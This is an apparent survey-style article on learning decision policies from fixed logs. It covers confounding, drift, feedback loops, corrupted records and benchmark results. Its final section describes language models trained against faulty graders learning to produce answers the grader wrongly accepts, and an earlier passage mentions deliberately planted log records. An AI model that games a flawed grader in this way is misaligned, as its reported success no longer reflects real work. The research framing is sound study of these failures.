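|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 5.6–31.3% | 2.3–4.7% |
| 11 | 0.6–81% | 0.7–13.8% |

At Γ = 2, skipping reviews looks better even in its worst case, so the analysis leads to the wrong choice of policy. The true influence is much larger than Γ = 2 allows. Clerks left 74% of all invoices unreviewed, but only 21% of those that would go wrong without a review, so the odds of going unreviewed differ by a factor of 10.7. At Γ = 11, the ranges contain the true error rates but overlap too much to show which policy is better.

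The method then stays with a baseline policy the company has chosen. Kallus and Zhou prove that, if Γ is large enough, the resulting policy is worse than the baseline by at most an amount that shrinks as the log grows. The baseline must use only recorded information, so it can't be the clerks' own practice. The company gets 4.8% errors if the baseline is "review everything" and 11.6% if it is "review nothing".

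They tested the method on the hormone study, learning treatment rules from the records of 48,458 women and scoring the rules on 13,594 women in the trial. The score combined blood pressure with an artificial bonus for treatment. When the bonus was moderate, rules that ignored confounding did worse than treating nobody, while the new method did better than treating nobody for some values of Γ. When the bonus was large enough to make treatment good for almost everyone, the new method did worse than ordinary methods because it treated too few women.

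Choosing Γ is therefore the difficult part. Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out one recorded variable at a time and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, the odds changed by a factor of about 0.8 to 1.2, except when the omitted variable was a strong predictor such as age. This check reveals little about a hidden reason that matters more than any recorded variable, such as the clerks' suspicion. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) offers a firmer check for a job-training study that assigned eligibility at random. The paper uses that assignment as an instrument to obtain separate bounds, then compares the limit with them.

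### Hidden reasons in a chain of decisions

Confounding can get much worse when the same hidden reason affects several decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the decisions have no effect on the outcome. In an invoice version of this example, a supplier is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and this alone determines how the case ends. A clerk who senses the difference approves each step 59% of the time for a reliable supplier and 41% for an unreliable one, so the odds of approval are about twice as high for the reliable supplier (Γ = 2).

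After one approval, the odds that the supplier is reliable are 1.4 to 1. After ten, they are 32 to 1, so 97% of the cases with ten approvals end well. Even with unlimited records, an evaluation that ignores the hidden reason estimates a 97% success rate for "always approve" and 3% for "never approve", when both policies would succeed half the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that bounds which allow for hidden influence on every decision also widen exponentially and become useless beyond a handful of steps.

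Namkoong and colleagues obtain useful bounds by assuming that the hidden reason directly affected only one decision. This assumption might suit a bank where staff screen new clients for fraud and software makes all later decisions from logged data. They tested the idea on simulated sepsis patients, with five decisions and a true Γ of 5 at the first. Their bounds correctly ranked starting antibiotics immediately above withholding them for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while a simpler bound could distinguish the two only up to 1.75. In a simulation of therapy for autistic children with Γ = 2, standard evaluation ranked the worse of two treatment plans higher. The new bound showed that confounding alone could explain that plan's apparent advantage.

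### Copying a by-product of the decision

Adding columns to the log, the natural response to confounding, can create a different problem for behaviour cloning. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded driving very well, but on the road the network fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is still off.

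An invoice system might fill in a "reviewer" field as soon as a clerk decides an invoice needs review. A clone that relies on this field will reproduce the log almost perfectly. In live use the field is empty when each invoice arrives, so the clone never starts a review.

Testing the clone on unused rows of the log won't expose the mistake, because those rows contain the same by-product. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game. A network that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though collision counts varied widely between runs. In their own experiments, when they printed the previous action on the screen of a simple video game such as Pong, the clone's predictions improved but it played worse.

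Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs, then find which subset works. This requires running the candidate policies or asking an expert what to do in selected situations. On two simple control tasks, a few dozen trial runs recovered most of the lost performance, but such trials cannot be run from a log alone. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids live trials by targeting one known by-product, the previous action.

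Researchers still disagree about what causes these failures. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), some attribute them to the clone's own actions leading it into unfamiliar situations, not to confusion about causes. The paper adds that repeatedly consulting an expert, which is expensive, is the only fix shown to work on more than one such failure.

### When the process has changed

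Even a log that records every reason behind the actions taken describes only the process that produced it. Drift in that process can change what follows an action, what the outcome is worth, or which cases arrive.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, calculate how wrong a policy's estimated value can be after the first two kinds of change. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε_R is the largest change in the average reward for any state. For the next-state probabilities, ε_T is the largest total of the absolute changes, so if 5% of cases move from one next state to another, ε_T is 0.1. The error is at most

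1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a policy's value can't exceed 10. If only the rewards change, by 0.05, the error in that value is at most 0.5. If instead 5% of cases go somewhere new at each step, the error can reach 3.1, because a diverted case may lose all its later rewards. An agent that learned the best policy for the old process may fall short of the best policy for the new one by up to twice these amounts.

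These worst cases can occur in principle. Lobel and Parr construct one with two states, where the first gives a reward of 1 at every step, the second gives none, and a case that enters the second never returns. Their formula still improves on the older version, which allows an error of 4.5 in the same example. With γ = 0.99, the value itself can't exceed 100, but the older version allows an error of 495, compared with 83 under the new one.

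A change in the mix of cases needs a separate calculation. Suppose a policy makes errors on 2% of domestic invoices and 10% of foreign ones. If the log is 90% domestic, the policy's average error rate is 2.8%. When the foreign share rises from 10% to 40%, the average rises to 5.2%, even though the error rate for each type is unchanged. The 2.4-point increase is the change in share, 0.3, times the 8-point difference between the two error rates.

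If the log records the type, the company can correct the estimate by reweighting the old invoices to match the new mix. The best single decision for each type hasn't changed. However, a type with few records now makes up four times as large a share of the agent's work.

### How many old records to keep

Discarding old records usually reduces the error caused by drift, but it leaves fewer records to learn from. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) divides the error from using the latest r records into a statistical part, which shrinks as r grows, and a drift part, which usually grows.

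Suppose about half of all invoices need a correction, and this share rises by one percentage point every 1,000 invoices. An estimate of the share from the latest r invoices has a standard error of 50/√r percentage points and lags behind the current share by about r/2,000 points.

| Invoices kept | Statistical error (points) | Drift error (points) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
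| 1,400 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

Keeping 10,000 invoices is worse than keeping 100. The best window also depends on how often clerks take the action. If the same drift affects an action they take on only 1% of invoices, the best window is about 6,300 invoices, which contain 63 records of that action. Even then, the error is above 9 points. A single cut-off date for the whole log will therefore suit common decisions better than rare ones.

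In practice, nobody knows the speed of drift in advance. The 2023 paper proves that its algorithm can choose a window from the data alone and come within a constant factor of the best error bound. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) takes a similar approach to estimating the probabilities of separate outcomes, such as the next step of a case. Its algorithm starts with the latest record and enlarges the window while the data justify it.

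Some old records remain useful because conditions recur. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a policy will perform in a future period from past periods that share a feature with it, such as the day of the week or the season. A fitted model of rewards corrects imperfectly for other changes. Grouping periods into finer categories reduces the bias but leaves fewer records in each. In the paper's simulations, methods that ignored time did not necessarily learn better policies from larger logs.

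They also trained policies on a month of recommendations from a Chinese video app and evaluated them on the following month. Their method achieved an average score of 1.67, against 1.48 for the best alternative. With ten runs each and standard deviations of 0.63 and 0.31, that gap is smaller than its standard error. In the simulations, the method also had no advantage when time patterns explained little of the reward. An invoice department could use this approach for the month-end rush, but not for the arrival of scanners, which has no precedent in the log.

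A company might instead add records from other branches. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, warn that simply pooling data from different regions or periods can distort the estimated effect of a decision, especially when managers acted on market conditions that nobody recorded. Their method combines sources that each provide part of the needed information, using instrumental variables or recorded stand-ins for the hidden cause. The user has to specify which parts of the process differ between the sources. For example, if only the mix of suppliers differs, results for each supplier can carry over from one branch to another. The method's guarantees depend on these assumptions, and the researchers have so far tested it only in numerical experiments.

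### Training on one's own decisions

Once an agent is deployed, the next log records its own decisions. The agent that learned to skip reviews now produces 1,000 invoices without a review, and 11.6% of them have errors, far more than the predicted 3.3%. But the new log contains no reviews, so the only estimate of the error rate with review is still the old 14.2%. The retrained agent skips reviews again because 11.6% is still lower than 14.2%.

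*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the more general case in which deploying a policy changes the process itself, as when suppliers become careless because nobody checks their invoices. Each time the agent is retrained, it learns offline from data collected under its previous version. The paper gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable policy, meaning one that no longer changes when retrained on its own data.

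A stable policy need not be a good one. In a small simulation with five states and four actions in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the starting policy chose actions at random. This policy happened to be stable, so repeated retraining never changed it, while the paper's method found better policies. A process may also take time to respond to a new policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) considers processes that depend on their own past as well as on the current policy, so a log from the first month after launch may not show the policy's full effect.

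The feedback loop can create a bias where none existed. Suppose two suppliers both have errors on 10% of their invoices. In the first month, clerks review 50 invoices from each and happen to find six errors at supplier A and five at supplier B. An agent then assigns all 100 monthly reviews to the supplier with more recorded errors. After a year, the log contains about 116 errors for A and still five for B. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a proof by Ensign and colleagues that predictive policing can similarly grow more and more biased from an unbiased start, because its predictions lead to the arrests it is next trained on.

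Decisions can also change who appears in the log and bias the data used for evaluation. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes selection policies that discourage one group from applying, so that the group may eventually disappear from the candidate pool. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that users give feedback only on the items a system recommends, so adding that feedback to the test data biases the test in the same direction as the training.

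The company can break the loop by choosing some invoices for review at random instead of letting the agent decide. If it randomly selects 5% of 4,000 invoices, it will review 200. Based on the old log, it would expect 28 errors among them, but there will be only about 10.

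## Experiments that change or damage the log

To measure how much a poor log worsens an agent's performance in practice, researchers keep the task fixed, change only the log and train the agent again, nearly always in a simulator. The theorems on coverage and confounding leave this question open.

Fujimoto and colleagues included an early experiment of this kind in the paper that named extrapolation error. One agent learned to control a simulated robot by trial and error, while a second agent of the same design trained on the first one's records and never chose an action. The second agent performed much worse. In 2021, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney made a similar comparison, which they called tandem learning, on video games. Both agents received the same records in the same order, yet the passive one usually performed far worse. They attributed most of the gap to the combination of fixed records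 and a neural network that must generalise from them.

### Narrow logs from cautious operators

In both experiments, the records came from agents that were still exploring and so tried many different actions, which staff and plant controllers seldom do. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built the *NeoRL* benchmark around this difference, drawing on their own work in areas such as sales promotion and industrial control. It has 52 tasks in seven simulated domains, which also include stock trading and energy storage in buildings. For most domains, they trained an agent by trial and error and saved versions that performed about 25%, 50% and 75% as well as the best one. These versions produced logs of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 runs, taking their usual action at least 80% of the time and a randomly varied one otherwise.

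Three of the domains are simulated robots that also appear in D4RL, an older benchmark with more exploratory logs. The table shows how much conservative Q-learning improved on the average performance in a medium-quality log, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Robot | Gain from exploratory log (D4RL) | Gain from cautious log (NeoRL) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, with one leg | 54.6 | 22.5 |
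| Walker2d, with two legs | 63.7 | 14.3 |
| HalfCheetah, a runner | 10.3 | 8.6 |

Qin and colleagues compared four methods on each robot, and the gain was smaller with the cautious log in ten of the twelve comparisons. Besides exploration, the policies behind the two benchmarks also differ, and the D4RL figures come from earlier papers. Increasing the log from 100 to 1,000 runs of the same narrow kind improved five of the seven methods on average, but increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 improved only three.

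The six offline reinforcement-learning methods failed to outperform behaviour cloning in 152 of 312 comparisons, and only conservative Q-learning ranked significantly higher than cloning over the 52 tasks. Even this result overstates how well the methods would work in practice, because the researchers chose each method's settings by running the candidate policies in the simulator, whereas a company would have to choose them from old records. When Qin and colleagues chose from old records, using two standard forms of off-policy evaluation, cloning had the best average rank of all the learning methods.

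Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) looked at that choice more closely for Walker2d in an earlier version of *NeoRL*, scoring the candidate policies from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The policy that off-policy evaluation ranked first had an average true score of 0.09, while a policy picked at random would have averaged 0.43.

They also point out that it is easier to outperform the logged data than the policy in use. One Hopper policy scored 2,294 on its own but 1,551 with the noise they added to collect data. Conservative Q-learning, trained on 99 of the noisy runs, scored 2,207. This was much better than the log, but an operator who replaced the original policy with the new one would have lost performance.

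### Delays, disturbances and safety limits

After more years of applied work, several of the same researchers published *NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a set of seven simulated tasks with difficulties that the first benchmark lacked. In one task, water flows through a 100-metre pipeline, so a change at the inlet gate takes time to reach the outlet. The required flow also changes about three times per run. Another task simulates a diabetic patient whose meals and medication take effect gradually. In a third, wind pushes a rocket as it lands. In a fourth, a running robot must stay within safe limits, or the run ends with a large negative score.

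The policies behind these logs are mediocre and add no random variation. Most tasks come with 100,000 training records, but a nuclear-fusion task has only 2,000 because real fusion experiments are expensive. For a task with two masses joined by springs, the log comes from a simple feedback controller common in industry. Gao and colleagues warn that an agent can learn false relationships from such records, because a feedback controller changes its action in response to the readings it is trying to control.

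Delay makes it harder to convert a log correctly into states and actions. If the state contains only current readings, two identical states in the pipeline can lead to different flows, depending on the gate's earlier position. The agent's state therefore needs to include earlier gate settings, and the length of the delay determines how many.

*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on all seven tasks. The paper's own method, ACPO, adjusts how closely the agent must stay to the logged actions as training proceeds. RAMBO, one of the older methods, trains the agent in a model learned from the log.

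| Task | Log itself | Behaviour cloning | Conservative Q-learning | RAMBO | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water pipeline | 69.3 | 68.6 | 81.1 | 24.1 | 95.2 |
| Blood glucose | 73.9 | 75.1 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 94.9 |
| Rocket landing | 75.3 | 72.8 | 74.3 | −44.2 | 84.6 |
| Two masses | 56.6 | 65.1 | 70.2 | 76.2 | 74.9 |
| Running within limits | 73.6 | 70.2 | 71.2 | −422.4 | 67.1 |
| Average of all seven | 60.9 | 62.1 | 56.7 | −38.0 | 73.2 |

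Only one of the six older offline reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison had a higher average score than the log. Five of the six scored below 30 on blood glucose, where copying the log scored 75.1. ACPO did much better overall, but each score comes from three training runs, and the glucose result varied by about 13 points between them.

No method, including ACPO, matched the log's performance on the running task. The logging policy stayed within the limits, so the agent has few or no examples of what happens beyond them. This resembles the case of the shortcut that clerks used 3,000 times without an accident. An agent that tries to go faster cannot tell from such records which action will end the run.

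### When random decisions make a better log

In factory scheduling, records of random decisions can be more useful for training than records of good ones. Each job consists of operations in a fixed order, and the scheduler repeatedly picks the next operation and a machine for it, aiming to finish the last job as early as possible. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) generated problems of this kind and solved them with simple dispatching rules, with a genetic algorithm that gradually improves a population of schedules, and by choosing at random. They then trained the same agent on each log.

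Two measures from a 2022 study by Schweighofer and colleagues describe the logs. Trajectory quality is the average return, rescaled to between 0 and 1. State–action coverage is the number of distinct state–action pairs in a log, divided by the number in a reference log. The last two columns of the table show how much longer the agent's schedules took than the best known ones. In the first of these columns, the agent took its top-rated action every time. In the second, it sampled 100 schedules and kept the best.

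| Log | Quality | Coverage | Top-rated actions | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 0.58 | 1.0 | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.89 | 3.0 | 13.1% | 6.4% |
| Both | 0.81 | 4.0 | 11.3% | 5.9% |
| Random | 0.58 | 7.7 | 10.7% | 5.9% |

The random scheduler's best schedules took 28% longer than the best known, so the agent learned far more than its examples showed directly. Across these logs and some variants of the dispatching-rule log, coverage had a correlation of −0.95 with the agent's shortfall, while quality had no significant correlation. Log size explains some of the difference in coverage, since the random log has 100 schedules per problem and the dispatching-rule log has only 16. But the genetic algorithm's log has 200 and covers less than half as many distinct decisions as the random log.

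The advantage of random data is less certain than it appears from the ranking. The 13.1% result for the agent trained on the genetic algorithm's log varied by about 2 points between training runs, and when the agent could draw 100 schedules, the random log only tied with the combined one. When the researchers trained on the smallest problems alone, all four logs gave results between 11.6% and 11.9%. The genetic algorithm itself, at 6.7%, still did better than the agent did with its top-rated choices. However, the results show that a log of random decisions can be about as useful as a log of good ones.

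The effect of the log's quality depends on the learning method. Behaviour cloning did best with the genetic algorithm's log, because it copies the logged actions and so depends on how good they are. Implicit Q-learning, which never estimates the value of an action outside the log, did slightly worse with random data than with any other log. The methods that gained from random data do estimate those values, and records of bad actions correct the estimates. These records let the agent distinguish an action that turned out badly from one that nobody has tried.

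Schweighofer and colleagues found the opposite order on standard benchmarks, where random logs were the worst and logs from a slightly noisy expert the best. Van Remmerden and colleagues attribute the difference to two features of scheduling. First, every decision earns a reward equal to its exact effect on the finishing time so far, so even a poor schedule contains accurate information about each step. Second, a schedule has the same number of steps however bad it is, so random decisions still reach the later stages of the problem. In many video games and robot tasks, a random agent fails early, so its log contains little information about the situations a competent agent would meet.

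They tested the explanation by removing these features one at a time.

| Change to the log | Genetic algorithm | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| 10% chance of stopping at each step | 38.0% | 39.1% |
| Every negative reward set to −1 | 17.6% | 20.5% |
| Reward only at the end | 12.9% | 13.7% |

The random log's small lead disappeared in all three cases, as the explanation predicts, although each difference is within the variation between runs. The first change is also drastic, because these problems have about 50 steps, and with a 10% chance of stopping at each one, only about 1 schedule in 200 reaches the end.

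The scheduling and robot results are therefore more consistent than they first appear. Varied records help when they cover the situations that a good policy will face and when the rewards show which variations were worse. An invoice process often lacks both features, because its cases differ in length and the most important reward arrives at the end. Outside a simulator, a factory that scheduled at random to improve its log would also have to work through those longer schedules.

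### Scoring a log before training

A company would like to know whether its log is good enough before it pays for training. Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or Not?*, propose a score for this, the Bellman–Wasserstein distance, which compares the logged actions with random ones. It first estimates the value function Q of the logging policy. For each logged action a in state s, it draws random alternatives a′ and assigns each pair a cost:

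Q(s, a′) − ‖a′ − a‖²

The second term is the squared distance between the two actions. The method then matches the logged actions with the random ones so that the total of these terms is as small as possible, a calculation known as optimal transport, and uses that total as the score. This takes about ten minutes on an old graphics card, roughly a tenth of the time needed to train a policy.

On HalfCheetah, Asadulaev and colleagues' score rises from almost 0 for a random log to 1,186 for an expert's. Across various logs, their score correlated more strongly with the average performance of seven training methods on the same logs than simpler measures did, including the average reward.

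The new score has only a small advantage over the average reward. On the standard logs for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, both measures give the same ranking. For the five HalfCheetah logs, the correlation with later performance is 0.99 for the new score and 0.97 for the average reward. The two measures probably agree because the cost includes Q, which is higher throughout a log full of high rewards. The paper's explanation is also inconsistent with its results. It says a small distance indicates that random actions have low value and differ greatly from the logged ones, which would suggest a good log, but in the experiments the best logs have the largest distances.

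Other limits matter more for process logs. The score is calculated from the recorded rewards, so it cannot detect errors in them. Its scale also varies by task. An expert's log scores 391 on Hopper and 1,186 on HalfCheetah, so no single threshold separates good logs from bad. The method also needs a distance between actions, which is easy to define for two motor forces but has no obvious definition for holding an invoice and rejecting it. It also assumes that random behaviour is the worst kind, so it would probably give a low score to the random scheduling log, from which van Remmerden and colleagues' agent learned best.

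### Damaging one part of the record at a time

A log that is broad enough can still contain false entries. In an invoice log, for example, a wrong amount could corrupt the state, a hold recorded as an approval could corrupt the action, and a disputed payment marked as undisputed could corrupt the reward. If the system attaches the next row to the wrong case, the next state is false.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, damaged logs from simulated robots and tested several methods on them. In each test, they added random noise of one standard deviation to the state, action, reward or next state in 30% of a log's records. Two of the methods, EDAC and MSG, train a group of value networks and rely on the more pessimistic estimates. Both are among the best methods on clean data, but they lost a lot of performance,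 especially when the noise was in the states or next states.

Implicit Q-learning withstood noise in states, actions and rewards much better. It first estimates each logged action's advantage A, which is how much better its result is than the usual result in that state. It then imitates the log, giving each action a weight of exp(βA), where β sets how selective the imitation is. With β = 1, an action with an advantage of 2 gets a weight of 7.4, and one with −2 gets 0.14. A false reward changes these weights, but the agent still imitates actions that appear in the log.

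Behaviour cloning lost only 0.4% of its performance on average, but two of the four kinds of damage could not affect it because it doesn't use rewards or next states. Cloning also offers no chance to improve on the logged decisions, which is why Yang and colleagues prefer weighted imitation.

False next states hurt even implicit Q-learning, because its training target includes the value of the next state. The network may be estimating the value of a state that never occurs, and the estimate can be far too high or too low. Yang and colleagues found that false next states produced many extreme targets, while noise in the rewards hardly changed the distribution of targets.

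Ordinary training squares each error, so extreme targets have great influence. An error of 10 counts 100 times as much as an error of 1. The researchers switched to the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only linearly for large ones. If the changeover is at 1, an error of 10 counts only 19 times as much as an error of 1. The switch made the method considerably more robust to false next states. Rescaling all state variables to a common range also helped.

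They also prove a limit on the harm from damaged records. Apart from ordinary imitation error, the loss in value is at most a constant times √(Mζ/N), where N is the number of records, ζ measures the total damage and M measures coverage, as in the concentrability coefficient. Poor coverage therefore multiplies the effect of damage on the limit. If the total damage stays fixed while the log grows a hundredfold, the limit shrinks to a tenth. But if a faulty system keeps corrupting 30% of new records in the same way, ζ grows in proportion to N and a longer log doesn't lower the limit.

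*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that robust learning from a fixed log is generally impossible without knowing what share of the data is corrupted. An agent that can still try actions does not face the same barrier. A company rarely knows what share of its records is false, but it could estimate the share by checking a random sample of rows against the original invoices.

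Real logs probably have several kinds of damage at once. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) describes tests that damage the four parts of a record in turn, choosing a new random set of records each time. If each round damages 30% of the records, about 76% end up with at least one damaged part. A data-quality report that gives an error rate for each column can therefore make a log look much cleaner than it is for training.

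The same tests include damage chosen to do as much harm as possible. Deliberate errors can all push the agent in the same direction, whereas random errors partly cancel out, so a small number of deliberate errors may have an effect out of proportion to their share of the log. Methods that limit the influence of extreme records offer some protection, but planted records may not look extreme, so the company also has to control who can write to the log and track where each record came from.

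### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Researchers who study damaged logs have had trouble getting reward errors to affect results. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) reports that offline methods tend to withstand small random reward errors but fail when the errors are large, so the researchers multiplied their reward noise by 30.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went further and replaced every reward in a log with 0, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline methods, on D4RL's robots and on robot-arm manipulation tasks. On several Hopper logs, agents trained on wrong rewards ran better than both the logging policy and a behaviour clone, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true rewards. They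 also stayed upright for longer, although a reward of 0 does not favour staying upright and a reversed reward penalises running forward.

This result comes from the agent's pessimism and the way the logs end. A Hopper run stops when the robot falls, so the log contains nothing about what happens afterwards. For the tests with wrong rewards, the researchers also removed the records that mark a fall as the end of the run. A pessimistic agent therefore treats whatever follows a fall as very bad and learns to stay upright, which the log does cover. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct. In these logs, the robot also ran best in the longest runs, so staying within the recorded situations led to good running.

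The agent's penalty for missing steps can outweigh the rewards. Suppose a process has ten steps, and the log covers all ten on one route. On a second route, supervisors always stepped in after the fourth step, so the last six are missing. If every reward is 0 and the agent subtracts 1 point for each missing step, the first route is worth 0 and the second −6. If the rewards are reversed so that every logged step scores −0.5, the first route is worth −5 and the second −2 − 6 = −8, so the agent still prefers the first. If it subtracted only 0.4 points per missing step, the second route would be worth −2 − 2.4 = −4.4, and the agent would choose it.

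Behaviour cloning lacks this protection because it copies each decision without accounting for where it leads. Li and colleagues show this in a simple grid where the agent must reach a key and avoid lava. Runs that touched the lava ended early. A clone trained on this log failed, while a pessimistic agent reached the key with all three kinds of wrong reward.

A sufficiently pessimistic agent can provably learn a nearly optimal policy from wrong rewards if the log has a positive bias. Roughly, a log has this bias if any policy that looks good under the wrong rewards and keeps to behavior recorded in the log is also good under the true rewards. An expert's log can have it because the only way to keep to the recorded behavior is to act like the expert. A log from a mediocre policy can also have it if operators stop bad runs early.

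The robot-arm tasks have a similar bias for a different reason. Each log contains 110 runs, 100 of which came from a scripted controller with substantial noise added. A successful run ends with a signal that leads the agent to treat the final state as one it could stay in forever, while a failed run is cut off after 500 steps. ATAC and PSPI, the two methods with the strongest guarantees of pessimism, generally did at least as well as behaviour cloning even with wrong rewards. In many tasks, however, cloning beat offline learning with the true rewards.

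The effect fails in several situations:

- All runs in the HalfCheetah logs have 1,000 steps, so length gives no information about quality. Agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the logging policy or a clone.
- Some Hopper and Walker2d logs combine records from many different policies. They offer both good and bad ways to stay within the log, and agents need accurate rewards to choose between them.
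- Some methods are not pessimistic in the right way. Conservative Q-learning with wrong rewards failed almost completely on the Walker2d logs, even where ATAC and PSPI did well.

The bias can also favour the wrong behaviour, and Li and colleagues warn that even correct rewards may then fail to produce the right one. This could easily happen with an invoice log, where a good invoice takes three rows from arrival to payment while a disputed one goes back and forth for months. If the log doesn't clearly mark payment as a successful end, a pessimistic agent could treat short cases as dangerous and learn to keep invoices open.

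Yang and colleagues use Hopper to show that implicit Q-learning is robust to reward noise, but this robot can learn to run well even with reversed rewards, so the result may partly reflect the survival instinct. In scheduling, where every case has the same length, replacing the exact rewards with cruder ones raised the shortfall from about 12% to 18–20%. Reward errors that do no harm in one process may therefore be harmful in another.

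Li and colleagues suggest using wrong rewards as a control. They train the agent on zero, random and reversed rewards, take the lowest of the three true scores, and compare it with the best achievable score. If the best score is 100, a lowest score of 80 gives an estimated bias of 100/(100 − 80) = 5, and a lowest score of 20 gives 1.25. A high value means that the makeup of the log alone is enough for good performance, so a good result is weak evidence that the agent has learned from its rewards. The calculation needs true scores for all these policies, which a simulator can provide but a company's log cannot.

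The same mechanism offers a simple safety measure. On a benchmark for safe control, Li and colleagues deleted every record that incurred a safety cost and trained ordinary offline agents on the rest. These agents performed about as well as the best specialised methods and usually kept safety costs low, except on one family of tasks. The researchers call these results preliminary. The approach also needs someone to label the unsafe records correctly, and an accident discovered only in a later audit would stay in the training data.

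### What simulated benchmarks leave out

Gao and colleagues could not use real business data because of privacy and because nobody could safely test the resulting policies. They instead used simulators that reproduce particular difficulties, such as delay, and they do not present these as faithful copies of real systems. A low score therefore shows that a method struggles with the simulated difficulty, but a high score is weaker evidence that the method would work in a plant.

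The artificial damage is also more uniform than real damage. In the noise experiments, each record had the same chance of being altered, and the size of the error did not depend on the case. Mistakes in a real invoice log tend to cluster around one supplier, one clerk or one software update. An agent can learn a clustered mistake as if it were a rule, and averaging over more records from the same source will not remove it.

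Most of these logs also have no hidden reasons behind the decisions, because a program chose each action from the recorded state. A clerk, by contrast, may react to a phone call that isn't in the log. Noise in the recorded states creates mild confounding, because the program acted on the true reading and the log contains a different one. But random noise does not make the logging policy more careful with dangerous cases, and that extra care made reviews look harmful in the invoice example.

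These experiments also mostly leave out drift, because researchers usually test the agent in the same simulator that produced the log, where the rules of the process stay the same. The researchers also know the true reward, even when they hide it from the agent, so they can evaluate the policy against it. But an organisation whose reward formula overlooks duplicate payments will overlook them again when it evaluates the new policy.

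Average scores can also hide rare disasters. Qin and colleagues ran each policy 1,000 times, but even 1,000 runs without an accident would rule out only accident rates above about 3 in 1,000, by the same calculation as for the clerks' shortcut.

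## Experiments on language models rewarded by faulty graders

A false reward in a fixed log stays the same however long an agent trains on it. But when a language model trains by attempting recorded problems, a grader scores each new attempt, so the model can find answers that the grader wrongly accepts and learn to produce more of them.

### How scores steer training

Developers mostly use this kind of practice for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. They call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they call the grader a verifier. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often between 4 and 16, and the grader gives each one a score of 1 or 0. The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then calculates an advantage for each answer:

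advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

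A grader's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Its errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. In that case, a correct answer scores 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one scores FPR. The difference between them is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

With a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, correct answers average a reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, so J is 0.7. If a quarter of the answers are correct, the group average is 0.375. A correct answer is then 0.525 above the average, compared with 0.75 under a perfect grader, and a wrong one is 0.175 below it, compared with 0.25. Both distances are 70% of what they would be under a perfect grader. Dividing by the standard deviation lowers this to 63% in this example, but a correct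 answer still has the higher advantage.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into a model of a whole training run. If p is the share of wrong answers, it changes at the rate

−η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. When J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and random errors only delay this. When J is zero there is no systematic progress, and when J is negative wrong answers take over. The formula also gives no change when p is 1, so practice cannot teach a solution that the model never produces.

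They tested the model by training a small language model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly changing the test results. Before training, the language model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
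| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

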